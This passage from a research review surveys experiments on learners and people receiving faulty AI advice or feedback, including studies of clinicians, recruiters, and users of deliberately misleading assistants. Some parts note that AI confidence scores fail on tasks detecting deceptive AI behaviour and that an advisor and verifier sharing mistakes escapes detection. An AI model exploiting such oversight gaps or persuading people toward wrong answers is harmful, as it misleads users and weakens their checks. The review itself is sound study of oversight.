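To test advice more misleading than random actions, which do not point the robot in a wrong direction, Kadkol and Wong wrote bad, good and best advice by hand for three tasks. They again used the copying method. In the two easier tasks, all the learners reached similar returns within 1 million moves. In the key-and-box task, the bad advice could be to open the door before the robot had the key. Learners given this advice levelled off at returns near 0.1, while the others started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

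### How much wrong advice earlier learners tolerated

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Ask-AC*, built a learner that asks for advice when it is uncertain. Asking is one of its possible actions, so it learns from rewards whether asking helps. The advisor was a trained program that answered with the action it would have taken itself, but the experimenters replaced a set share of its answers with random actions. In two games, the learner did at least as well as one without an advisor when more than 40% of the answers came from the trained program. The share of right answers was higher than that, because a random action is sometimes right. In a game with four actions, for example, 40% of answers from the program would mean 55% right answers.

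The learner also trains itself to imitate each answer, so it can still learn the advisor's mistakes. Ten people advised learners in a game with a key and a door. Learners with less skilled advisors often did poorly at first, though all of them eventually did well. Some then got slightly worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to advisors who lost concentration and gave wrong answers.

Even correct advice can be given too often. In the largest version of the key-and-door game, a learner with constant advice needed 37% as many moves as an unaided learner to reach the same return, while the learner that asked for advice needed 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that constant advice left too little room for exploration.

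Wrong advice can do more damage if the learner stores it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard test called mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The car loses a point for every move. A simulated advisor recommended the right action 94.9% of the time, and the learner stored each recommendation to reuse in the same situation.

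A learner that always obeyed its stored advice did well for a few attempts, but wrong recommendations accumulated until the car could no longer build up enough speed. Another learner followed stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often with each attempt. It kept outperforming the unaided learner because it gradually came to rely on its own estimates. When only 47% of recommendations were right, however, this gradual shift was not enough, and a learner that discarded each recommendation after one use did better.

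Correct advice can also do harm. Bignold and colleagues gave one learner a rule that covered only the bottom of the valley, where it matched the best strategy. The learner ended up performing worse than an unaided one, probably because it kept following the rule for too long. In a driving game, two rules for steering away from obstacles were sometimes wrong because they ignored speed, which also earned reward, but they still helped the learner.

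A mistake in a general rule can affect many situations. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes a submarine game in which an expert can tell the learner to move up whenever oxygen is low, regardless of what else is in view. The learner can become less likely to follow such a rule over time, but whenever it does, the method raises the estimated value of the recommended action above that of every alternative. A wrong rule would therefore distort the learner's estimates as well as its choices, and later rewards would have to correct both.

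The choice of learning algorithm matters too. The forced-loss example from Plisnier and colleagues, a calculation rather than a training run, also covers SARSA, which values each situation by the action the learner actually takes next. SARSA avoids the loss that Q-learning cannot, but it still can't fully ignore optional bad advice.

Policy-gradient methods avoid both problems but assume that the learner chose its own actions. Plisnier and colleagues found that even a robust modern version failed to learn when outside instructions overrode its choices, however rarely. To address this, they built policy shaping into the learner's network so that training accounts for the advice.

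### Recommending actions or scoring them

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared people who recommended a learner's next action (advisors) with people who scored its last one (verifiers). The learner controlled a car in the mountain car task, and the participants were 20 students with no experience of machine learning. All the students first heard an explanation of the best strategy. Ten then recommended left or right, while the other ten approved or disapproved of the car's last action. Both groups had about half a second to respond to each move.

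The recommendations were right 94.9% of the time and the scores only 48.5%. The students who recommended actions also responded to more moves, 47% compared with 27% for those who scored them. With only ten people in each group, the gap in response rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the gap in accuracy could not.

Much of the accuracy gap may come from slow reactions. If a student presses a key too late, the response applies to the next move. In mountain car, the right action seldom changes from one move to the next, so a late recommendation is usually still right. But an untrained car acts almost at random, so a late score is often wrong because it applies to a different action from the one the student judged. Consistent with this, the recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the right action changes. If the car had waited for each score, the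 gap might have been much smaller.

The students also approved too readily, since 66% of their scores were positive. If the car's actions were right half the time, these averages imply that students approved about 65% of right actions and 68% of wrong ones, a J of −0.03. If a third of the actions were right, the figures would be 72% and 63%, a J of 0.09. In both cases, the scores gave almost no information about which actions were right.

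Recommendations from an advisor and scores from a verifier would not have been equally useful even at equal accuracy. Mountain car has three possible actions, so a random recommendation is right a third of the time, while a random score is right half the time. An accuracy of 48% is therefore better than guessing for an advisor but slightly worse than guessing for a verifier.

Simulated scores with this accuracy nevertheless helped in the experiments with stored advice. A learner that stored the scores and gradually stopped using them learned faster than an unaided one, although more than half of the scores were wrong. A learner that used each score once and kept receiving new ones never found the best solution. Bignold and colleagues credit the gradual discarding of scores, which explains why the scores did no lasting harm but not why they helped, since their J was near 0. Random bonuses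 and penalties may have made the car explore more, but the experiments did not test this. When accuracy fell to 24%, a J of about −0.5, neither learner solved the task, even though the game's own rewards were still correct.

Bignold and colleagues describe a 2013 simulation in which Griffith and colleagues gave recommendations and scores the same accuracy. Recommendations helped more in most cases, whatever the accuracy. However, they had an advantage because they contain more information. A choice among eight actions carries three bits, while a verdict of right or wrong carries one.

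Plisnier and colleagues found that recommendations had a similar advantage when a simulated robot had to cross several rooms. About 1,000 recommendations over 1,000 attempts improved the robot's returns from early on. The same number of scores made no clear difference at first and only a slight one towards the end. In another test, 700 recommendations led to slightly better final behaviour than 10,000 penalties. Plisnier and colleagues do not report how these results change with the accuracy of the advice.

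Bignold and colleagues do not describe the rewards used in the 2013 experiment. In all the other experiments, the learner received the scores in addition to the game's own correct rewards. Those results therefore concern adding a second verifier for a learner that already has a good one. They may not hold for a learner whose only verifier is faulty.

### The same noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, withheld the game's own reward during training. They simulated six kinds of human feedback:

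- ratings of short clips of behaviour, from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a type of situation and action
- comparisons of two descriptions

For each kind, the researchers trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good an action is, and then trained simulated robots and cars to earn the predicted rewards. Demonstrations are normally a form of advice, but here the researchers used them only to train the verifier. The study therefore compares ways of building a verifier and cannot show the effect of a bad advisor.

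Metz and colleagues used a single setting, β, to add errors on comparable scales to all six kinds of feedback. At β = 0.5, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of half the ten-point scale, and the noise in a description has a standard deviation of half the range of values in the data. Both the ratings and the descriptions are then restricted to the allowed range. A comparison is wrong only if noise in the underlying rewards reverses the order of the two clips, so errors occur mostly between clips with similar rewards. For demonstrations, the noise at this setting is half the standard deviation of the recorded situations and actions.

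"Comparable" thus means the same setting relative to each feedback type's own scale, not that the same share of the feedback is wrong or that people would make errors of this size. The scales are not quite equivalent either. Because a standard deviation is at most half the range, demonstrations nominally received at most half as much noise, relative to range, as ratings and descriptions. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may underestimate human errors in comparisons, since a person can press the wrong button even when one clip is clearly better.

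As noise in the feedback increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with and changed less. This ranking did not hold consistently for the robots' final performance. For most robots, performance was most robust to noise in descriptions, but such noise badly affected a swimming robot. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. Each noise level had only three runs, so small differences between kinds of feedback are not reliable.

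A reward model's accuracy also predicted performance poorly. A simulated humanoid performed almost as well as the expert when trained with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward, while a four-legged robot did much worse than the expert with models that correlated strongly.

### Varying both errors in one learner

None of the studies described here varies both errors in the advice and errors in the reward for the same learner. The experiments with stored advice come closest, because the same type of learner received either recommendations or scores at set levels of accuracy. But no learner received both, and the less accurate advisors also gave advice less often. The results in this section also cannot be compared directly with those for faulty rewards, because the learners here played small games, while most learners trained on faulty rewards were language models that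 solved mathematics or programming problems.

The key-and-box task would suit a combined experiment. The advisor could be right on 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of moves, and the verifier could have a J of 1, 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1, which gives 16 combinations. All learners would receive the same amount of advice and be scored with a correct reward that they never saw. Runs without advice at each level of J would show how much the advice contributed. Each combination would need many more than five runs, because the results varied so much in the original experiment.

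Errors in the advisor and the verifier would probably interact. Suppose an unaided robot completes the task once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier rewards every success but also 1% of failures. The robot would then receive about ten undeserved rewards for each deserved one. If advice raised its success rate to 20%, it would receive 25 deserved rewards for each undeserved one. Good advice could therefore make a mediocre verifier usable. A poor verifier would also delay the discovery of bad advice, as the theory for random errors predicts.

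The experiment should also include systematic errors, and in some runs the advisor and the verifier should make the same one. For example, the advisor could send the robot to the wrong box and the verifier could reward it for picking it up. The learner could not discover this mistake from its rewards. In other runs, the advisor could favour one wrong box and the verifier another, with the same error rates as before. The difference in performance would measure the harm done by sharing mistakes, which is a risk for any developer who uses one AI model as both advisor and verifier.

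## Experiments with people who receive wrong AI advice

The learners in the training runs could make thousands of attempts, while people see far fewer cases and bring their own knowledge and habits. Experimenters usually compare the team's score with the scores of the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision. The paper reports Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Teams scored well above people working alone (g = 0.64) but below whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07), so on average they did not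 achieve complementarity.

The result depended heavily on which member was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed the people, the team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. If the two members' errors were independent, at least one member would be right about 88% of the time on hotel reviews and 95% on birds, so the bird teams came much closer to that limit.

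Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler factor may also contribute, because the benchmark is the score of whichever member does better alone. A person who ignores all advice scores the same as she would alone, so she matches the benchmark if she is better than the AI and falls below it if she is worse. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if both groups judged advice equally well.

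Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments. A follow-up, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), groups the same experiments by whether participants received outcome feedback. The pooled scores combine trials where the advice was right with trials where it was wrong, so they cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from bad advice and how much from bad checking.

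### How often people accept right and wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did separate the two in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether each of 16 asking prices was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict based on photographs and technical data, and was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the data alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both additions.

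The table gives the results, with the decider's J (the share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted) calculated from them:

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Team accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.12 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.09 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.12 |
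| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.13 |

In the first row, team accuracy is 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%, and J is 0.678 − 0.562 = 0.116. In the last row, accuracy is 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%, and J is 0.774 − 0.646 = 0.128. The fuller display raised accuracy by 5.1 points but J by only 0.012. If J had stayed at 0.116 while acceptance of right advice rose to 77.4%, accuracy would still have reached 66.6%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from people agreeing with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four.

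All four groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. To beat it, participants would have had to override wrong advice more than three times as readily as right advice, but they did so only 1.3 to 1.6 times as readily. A J of 0.12 is no better than a person would get by ignoring the AI and judging 56% of prices correctly.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and the data led to the same verdict. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, yet participants who saw agreement accepted the advice more often. Showing separate verdicts might raise J in a system where agreement does predict accuracy. The study also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the AI helped.

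In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions from tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini offered its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The difference between these rates, known as Youden's J, was 0.16.

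The 122 questions behind these figures were among those the AI was least confident about, and it answered only 38% of them correctly. The participants were also not specialists. The 61% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how often people accept wrong advice, and it overstates the harm. On the questions the AI got wrong, people were right 19.3% of the time without advice and 24.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have given another wrong answer without the advice. Even those who rejected the AI's wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, since they still had to find the right answer.

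When the AI was right, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Over all 122 questions, people scored 38.3% with advice and 28.4% without it, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. People's small lead over the AI did not come from catching its errors often enough to be useful.

### Right advice that people reject

Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires knowing what the person would have answered without it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected seven medical datasets with this information. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, cover only cases where the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

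| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
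| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

For knee scans, the radiologists switched to the AI's correct answer in 46 of the 284 cases where their own was wrong, missing 238 corrections. In the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times and made a harmful switch 21 times. Missed corrections outnumbered harmful switches in six of the seven datasets. The exception was bowel lesions, where the endoscopists accepted most correct advice but also gave up 540 correct answers of their own.

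Only the last three teams in the table outperformed both members. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. The counts better fit the explanation that these teams fell short because clinicians rejected most of the AI's right advice. They were already rejecting most of its wrong advice. In those four datasets, clinicians who began with the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI disagreed.

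These clinicians relied on the AI far less than the participants in Xu and colleagues' study did. The clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, whereas the other participants saw it first. People often defend a first judgment, so the order could explain much of the difference, although the two groups also differed in expertise and tasks. Using a real AI may matter too. Clinicians accepted correct advice most often in the two studies that used a real AI system, on bowel lesions and spinal X-rays. In the other five, the experimenters simulated the AI.

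In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined how radiologists weigh an AI's predictions. Professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's prediction did not consistently do so. It tended to help when its confidence was high and to hurt when its confidence was low.

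The researchers compared each radiologist's estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated it as independent evidence although both were based on the same image.

A made-up example shows the effect of counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it multiplies them by 4. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If the AI's warning rests on the same shadow, the warning adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

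Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the first mistake but could worsen the second, because it would give more weight to evidence they had already used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### A second person to break ties

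Berger and colleagues studied the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that avoids the problem by not asking people to judge advice. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who also has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying bowel lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the procedure using judgments that people had already made without AI. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

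The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from almost zero for beer reviews to 6.6 points for fake hotel reviews. The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all used fake hotel reviews, where people working alone scored only 51%.

If h is a person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

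ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers the case where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers the case where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and the third covers the case where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. For advice, the first term is the same, but the final h becomes the chance of rejecting wrong advice in the second term and the chance of accepting right advice in the third. The tree therefore uses people's skill at the task in place of their skill at judging advice.

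Tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 47% when it was wrong. The second figure is lower because people tend to err on the same cases as the AI. People with advice switched to right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, the person disagreed with a right AI in about 21 and with a wrong AI in about 13. Tie-breakers would decide about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13 correctly, for a total of 21. People with advice would decide about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13 correctly, for a total of 17 or 18.

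Berger and colleagues explain the gap with the two signal-detection measures mentioned earlier, skill at telling right advice from wrong (d′) and general bias for or against advice (c):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice. The researchers conclude that people who receive advice are not good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and that they also accept advice too rarely.

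The pooled percentages suggest that the second fault accounts for most of the difference. People with advice have a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. If choosing the AI's answer counts as accepting it, tie-breakers have a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. Tie-breakers are only slightly better than people with advice at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but they side with the AI much more often. An AI working alone would also get 21 of the 34 disagreements right, so on these averages the tree is about as accurate as the AI.

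The tree's accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the task. On book reviews, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 95%. On fake hotel reviews, where people were 51% accurate and the AI 87%, it gives only 69%, because a tie-breaker who is nearly guessing rejects good advice. The method is most attractive when people and the AI are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which likewise found that mixed groups beat people or AI systems alone because their errors partly cancelled out.

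A bad advisor also harms the tree more than it harms people who take advice in the ordinary way. The tree scored 10.4 points above people with advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points below them when it was wrong. At the datasets' average AI accuracy of 77%, the gains outweigh the losses. If both gaps stayed the same, the tree's lead would shrink by 0.22 points for each point of AI accuracy lost and reach zero at an AI accuracy of about 53%.

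The extra accuracy costs extra human work, because a second person had to judge between 20% and 49% of cases. Dividing this share by the gain in accuracy gives the number of extra judgments needed for one more right decision:

| Task | Gain over advice, in points | Cases with a second person | Extra judgments per additional right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 38% | 7 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 49% | 7 |
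| Bowel lesions, experts | 2.2 | 20% | 9 |
| Skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 3.3 | 33% | 10 |
| Bowel lesions, non-experts | 1.1 | 25% | 22 |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | 30% | about 110 |

The last figure is very uncertain because the gain for beer reviews could be zero. Getting nine more expert opinions to correct one diagnosis might be worthwhile for a suspected cancer, but getting seven more to correct one judgment of a hotel review probably isn't, especially as the AI alone would do better on that task.

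The benefit also depends on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, a weak first judge did 17 points better than with advice when a high performer broke the tie, but about a point worse when a low performer did. A clinic could therefore have junior staff judge first and save its senior physicians for disagreements. The simulation cannot show how staff would behave in this arrangement. First judges might take less care if they know a colleague may settle the case, and tie-breakers might take more if they know two judgments conflict.

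### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

An advisor can make its own errors easier to catch. Li and Steyvers (2025) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*. In each of 100 trials, 110 people watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their answer. After each trial, they learned the right answer.

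The experimenters controlled how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for useless confidence and 1 for perfect confidence. In four groups the AI was always 66% accurate, and only the quality of its confidence differed:

| AI accuracy | Separation of right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
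|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right, the team was about as accurate as the AI. The team's accuracy rose by 11 points when confidence almost perfectly separated the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AI made just as many mistakes, but people could now tell which ones to override.

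This kind of confidence differs from *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user choose which answers to reject. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from showing confidence, since a display can help only if the confidence varies with correctness and the user learns to act on it.

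A confidence signal as good as the best one in this experiment may be hard to find in practice. Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. On their general set of questions, the best raw measure separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.80. On tasks that required detecting deceptive AI behaviour, every measure scored close to 0.50, and recalibration could not help because there was almost no signal to adjust. On those tasks, an overseer could not have used the AI's confidence to decide which verdicts needed a human check.

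### Can weaker advice make a better team?

In the last row of Li and Steyvers' results, people with a 55% accurate AI reached 78%, compared with 67% to 73% for those with a 66% accurate AI whose confidence was much less informative. When the 66% accurate AI's confidence was equally informative, people did about as well with either AI, so these results don't show that a less accurate advisor helps.

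That tie may overstate the weaker AI's benefit, because the people who received its advice were four points more accurate before seeing any. In a simplified version of Li and Steyvers' model, in which a person is equally confident on every trial, ideal users with these starting accuracies would reach about 82% accuracy with the stronger AI and 78% with the weaker one. The experiment shows that informative confidence can compensate for lower accuracy, but it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate AI when confidence is equally informative.

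Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested another way weaker advice might help, by keeping people alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on the applications and more often simply accepted the AI's recommendation. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved over time. These results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

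Here the advisor's quality changed how the decider checked the advice, whereas simple arithmetic about advice assumes that checking stays the same. A hypothetical case shows how much checking must improve to make up for a less accurate advisor. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and a recruiter accepts 95% of its right recommendations and overrides 20% of its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no decision, the team is right 83.8% of the time. If the AI's accuracy falls to 75% and the recruiter still accepts 95% of its right recommendations, she must override 50% of the wrong ones to keep the team's accuracy the same. If her extra suspicion also leads her to reject more right recommendations, she must override even more of the wrong ones.

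The recruiters' results suggest that such a change is possible for people who know the job well but usually don't try as hard as they could. It is much less likely for people who cannot judge the cases themselves. For example, the people who could barely spot fake hotel reviews had little skill to apply, however alert they were.

The pooled experiments are also evidence against using weaker AI advice as a general rule. People generally gained more from an AI that was better than they were, even though they didn't use all of its advantage. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, teams outscored unaided people by 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better than the people and by 0.46 when it was worse. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed.

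## Experiments with people who lack reliable feedback or must check AI work

Single-session experiments with wrong advice show how people treat a suggestion when it arrives. Over a longer period, people can also learn how far to trust the advisor if they find out which suggestions were right. An experiment has to vary the quality of both advice and feedback to compare the effects of bad advice and bad feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. In its experiments, an AI assistant's advice ranged from always right to always wrong, and people were either told the right answer after each decision or given no feedback.

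### Right and wrong assistants, with and without feedback

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and people got about half right. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, one at a time, and could change their answers. The experimenters told the assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the share of people who switched measures how much they still trusted it.

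In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation, while another 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about it for half of the participants.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to eight groups of 39 to 61, one for each combination of a reliable or unreliable assistant, feedback or none, and a conversation or a one-line hint. This time the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant's advice on it was always wrong.

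The table gives the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times out of 4 | Right 0 times out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
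| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

Without feedback, people treated an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row much like one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. When people did get feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected how they treated it.

The 67% figure is the share of people who gave up a right answer when an assistant with a perfect record argued against it, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI assistants from the start and that experience mostly lowers this trust. Experiment 3 fits that conclusion poorly. About 44% of people switched without feedback, and feedback on a good record raised that share by 23 points, while feedback on a bad record lowered it by the same amount.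 Trust had little room to rise in the first two experiments, where about 90% of people switched even without feedback.

Accurate feedback therefore protected people from a bad advisor but made them more vulnerable to a good advisor's mistakes. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile in ordinary use because a good advisor seldom errs, but Experiment 3 measured only the occasion when the good advisor was wrong.

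Feedback did not always lower trust enough. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. People who knew the assistant was often wrong also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

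Even without feedback, people caught some of the wrong advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, an assistant that disagreed with participants persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted the wrong arguments were no more suspicious of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

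People were better at telling right arguments from wrong ones when they were more confident in their first answer. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, right arguments succeeded only about 1 point more often than wrong ones when people were 50% confident, and 17 points more often when they were 90% confident. People often consult an AI on subjects they know little about, where they are least able to tell the two apart.

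Experiment 4 compared AI advisors with human ones. The 263 decision-makers were adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Their advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant instructed to argue for a given answer. After four right answers out of four, the AI changed people's minds 90% of the time, compared with 55% after two out of four. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the human advisors explained themselves badly. Even when they argued for a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the AI's.

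The sessions were short, with five conversations each, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. People with more at stake might have followed the assistant's record more closely.

### Missing feedback and false feedback

Jones and colleagues gave people either correct feedback or none, so they tested an absent verifier, not a faulty one. People without a verifier keep roughly the trust they started with, but a faulty verifier can move that trust in the wrong direction because people can judge the advisor's accuracy only by the verifier's marks.

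If the experimenters had reversed 20% of the feedback at random, an assistant that was wrong all four times would have appeared right at least twice in 18% of sessions. With 40% reversed, this would have happened in 52% of sessions. Over hundreds of conversations, people could again tell the two kinds of assistant apart, but few would wait that long before deciding which to trust.

The results for correct feedback also suggest that the two kinds of verifier error would cause different harms. People would probably keep trusting a bad assistant, or trust it more, if the feedback marked its wrong advice as right, and would probably abandon a good one if the feedback marked its right advice as wrong. Their response would depend on whether they doubted the feedback, which nobody in these experiments had reason to do. Jones and colleagues suggest future research on feedback from sources that people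 cannot fully trust.

### How people judge an advisor without feedback

Two older findings seem to contradict Jones and colleagues. In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events and gave them an advisor's estimates, each with a range. People came to rely more on the better advisors without learning the right dates. Jones and colleagues report that Yaniv and Kleinberger thought the advice itself gave clues. A very wide range or an estimate of 1450 for the US constitution suggests that the advisor is ignorant, while an estimate close to what the person half remembers suggests that the advisor is knowledgeable.

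Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found the same ability in a task without such clues. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and said which held more. They then heard one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Even those who heard no tone were influenced more by the more accurate advisors, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. But with only 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

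Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use their own answers as a substitute for feedback. If a person is right at rate a, an advisor is right at rate b, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right. The second covers the cases where both are wrong, which in a two-option task means they gave the same answer. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. An advisor with 80% accuracy would then agree with a participant about 63% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy would agree about 54% of the time. The better advisor would still agree more often, but the 20-point difference in accuracy would produce only about an 8-point difference in agreement.

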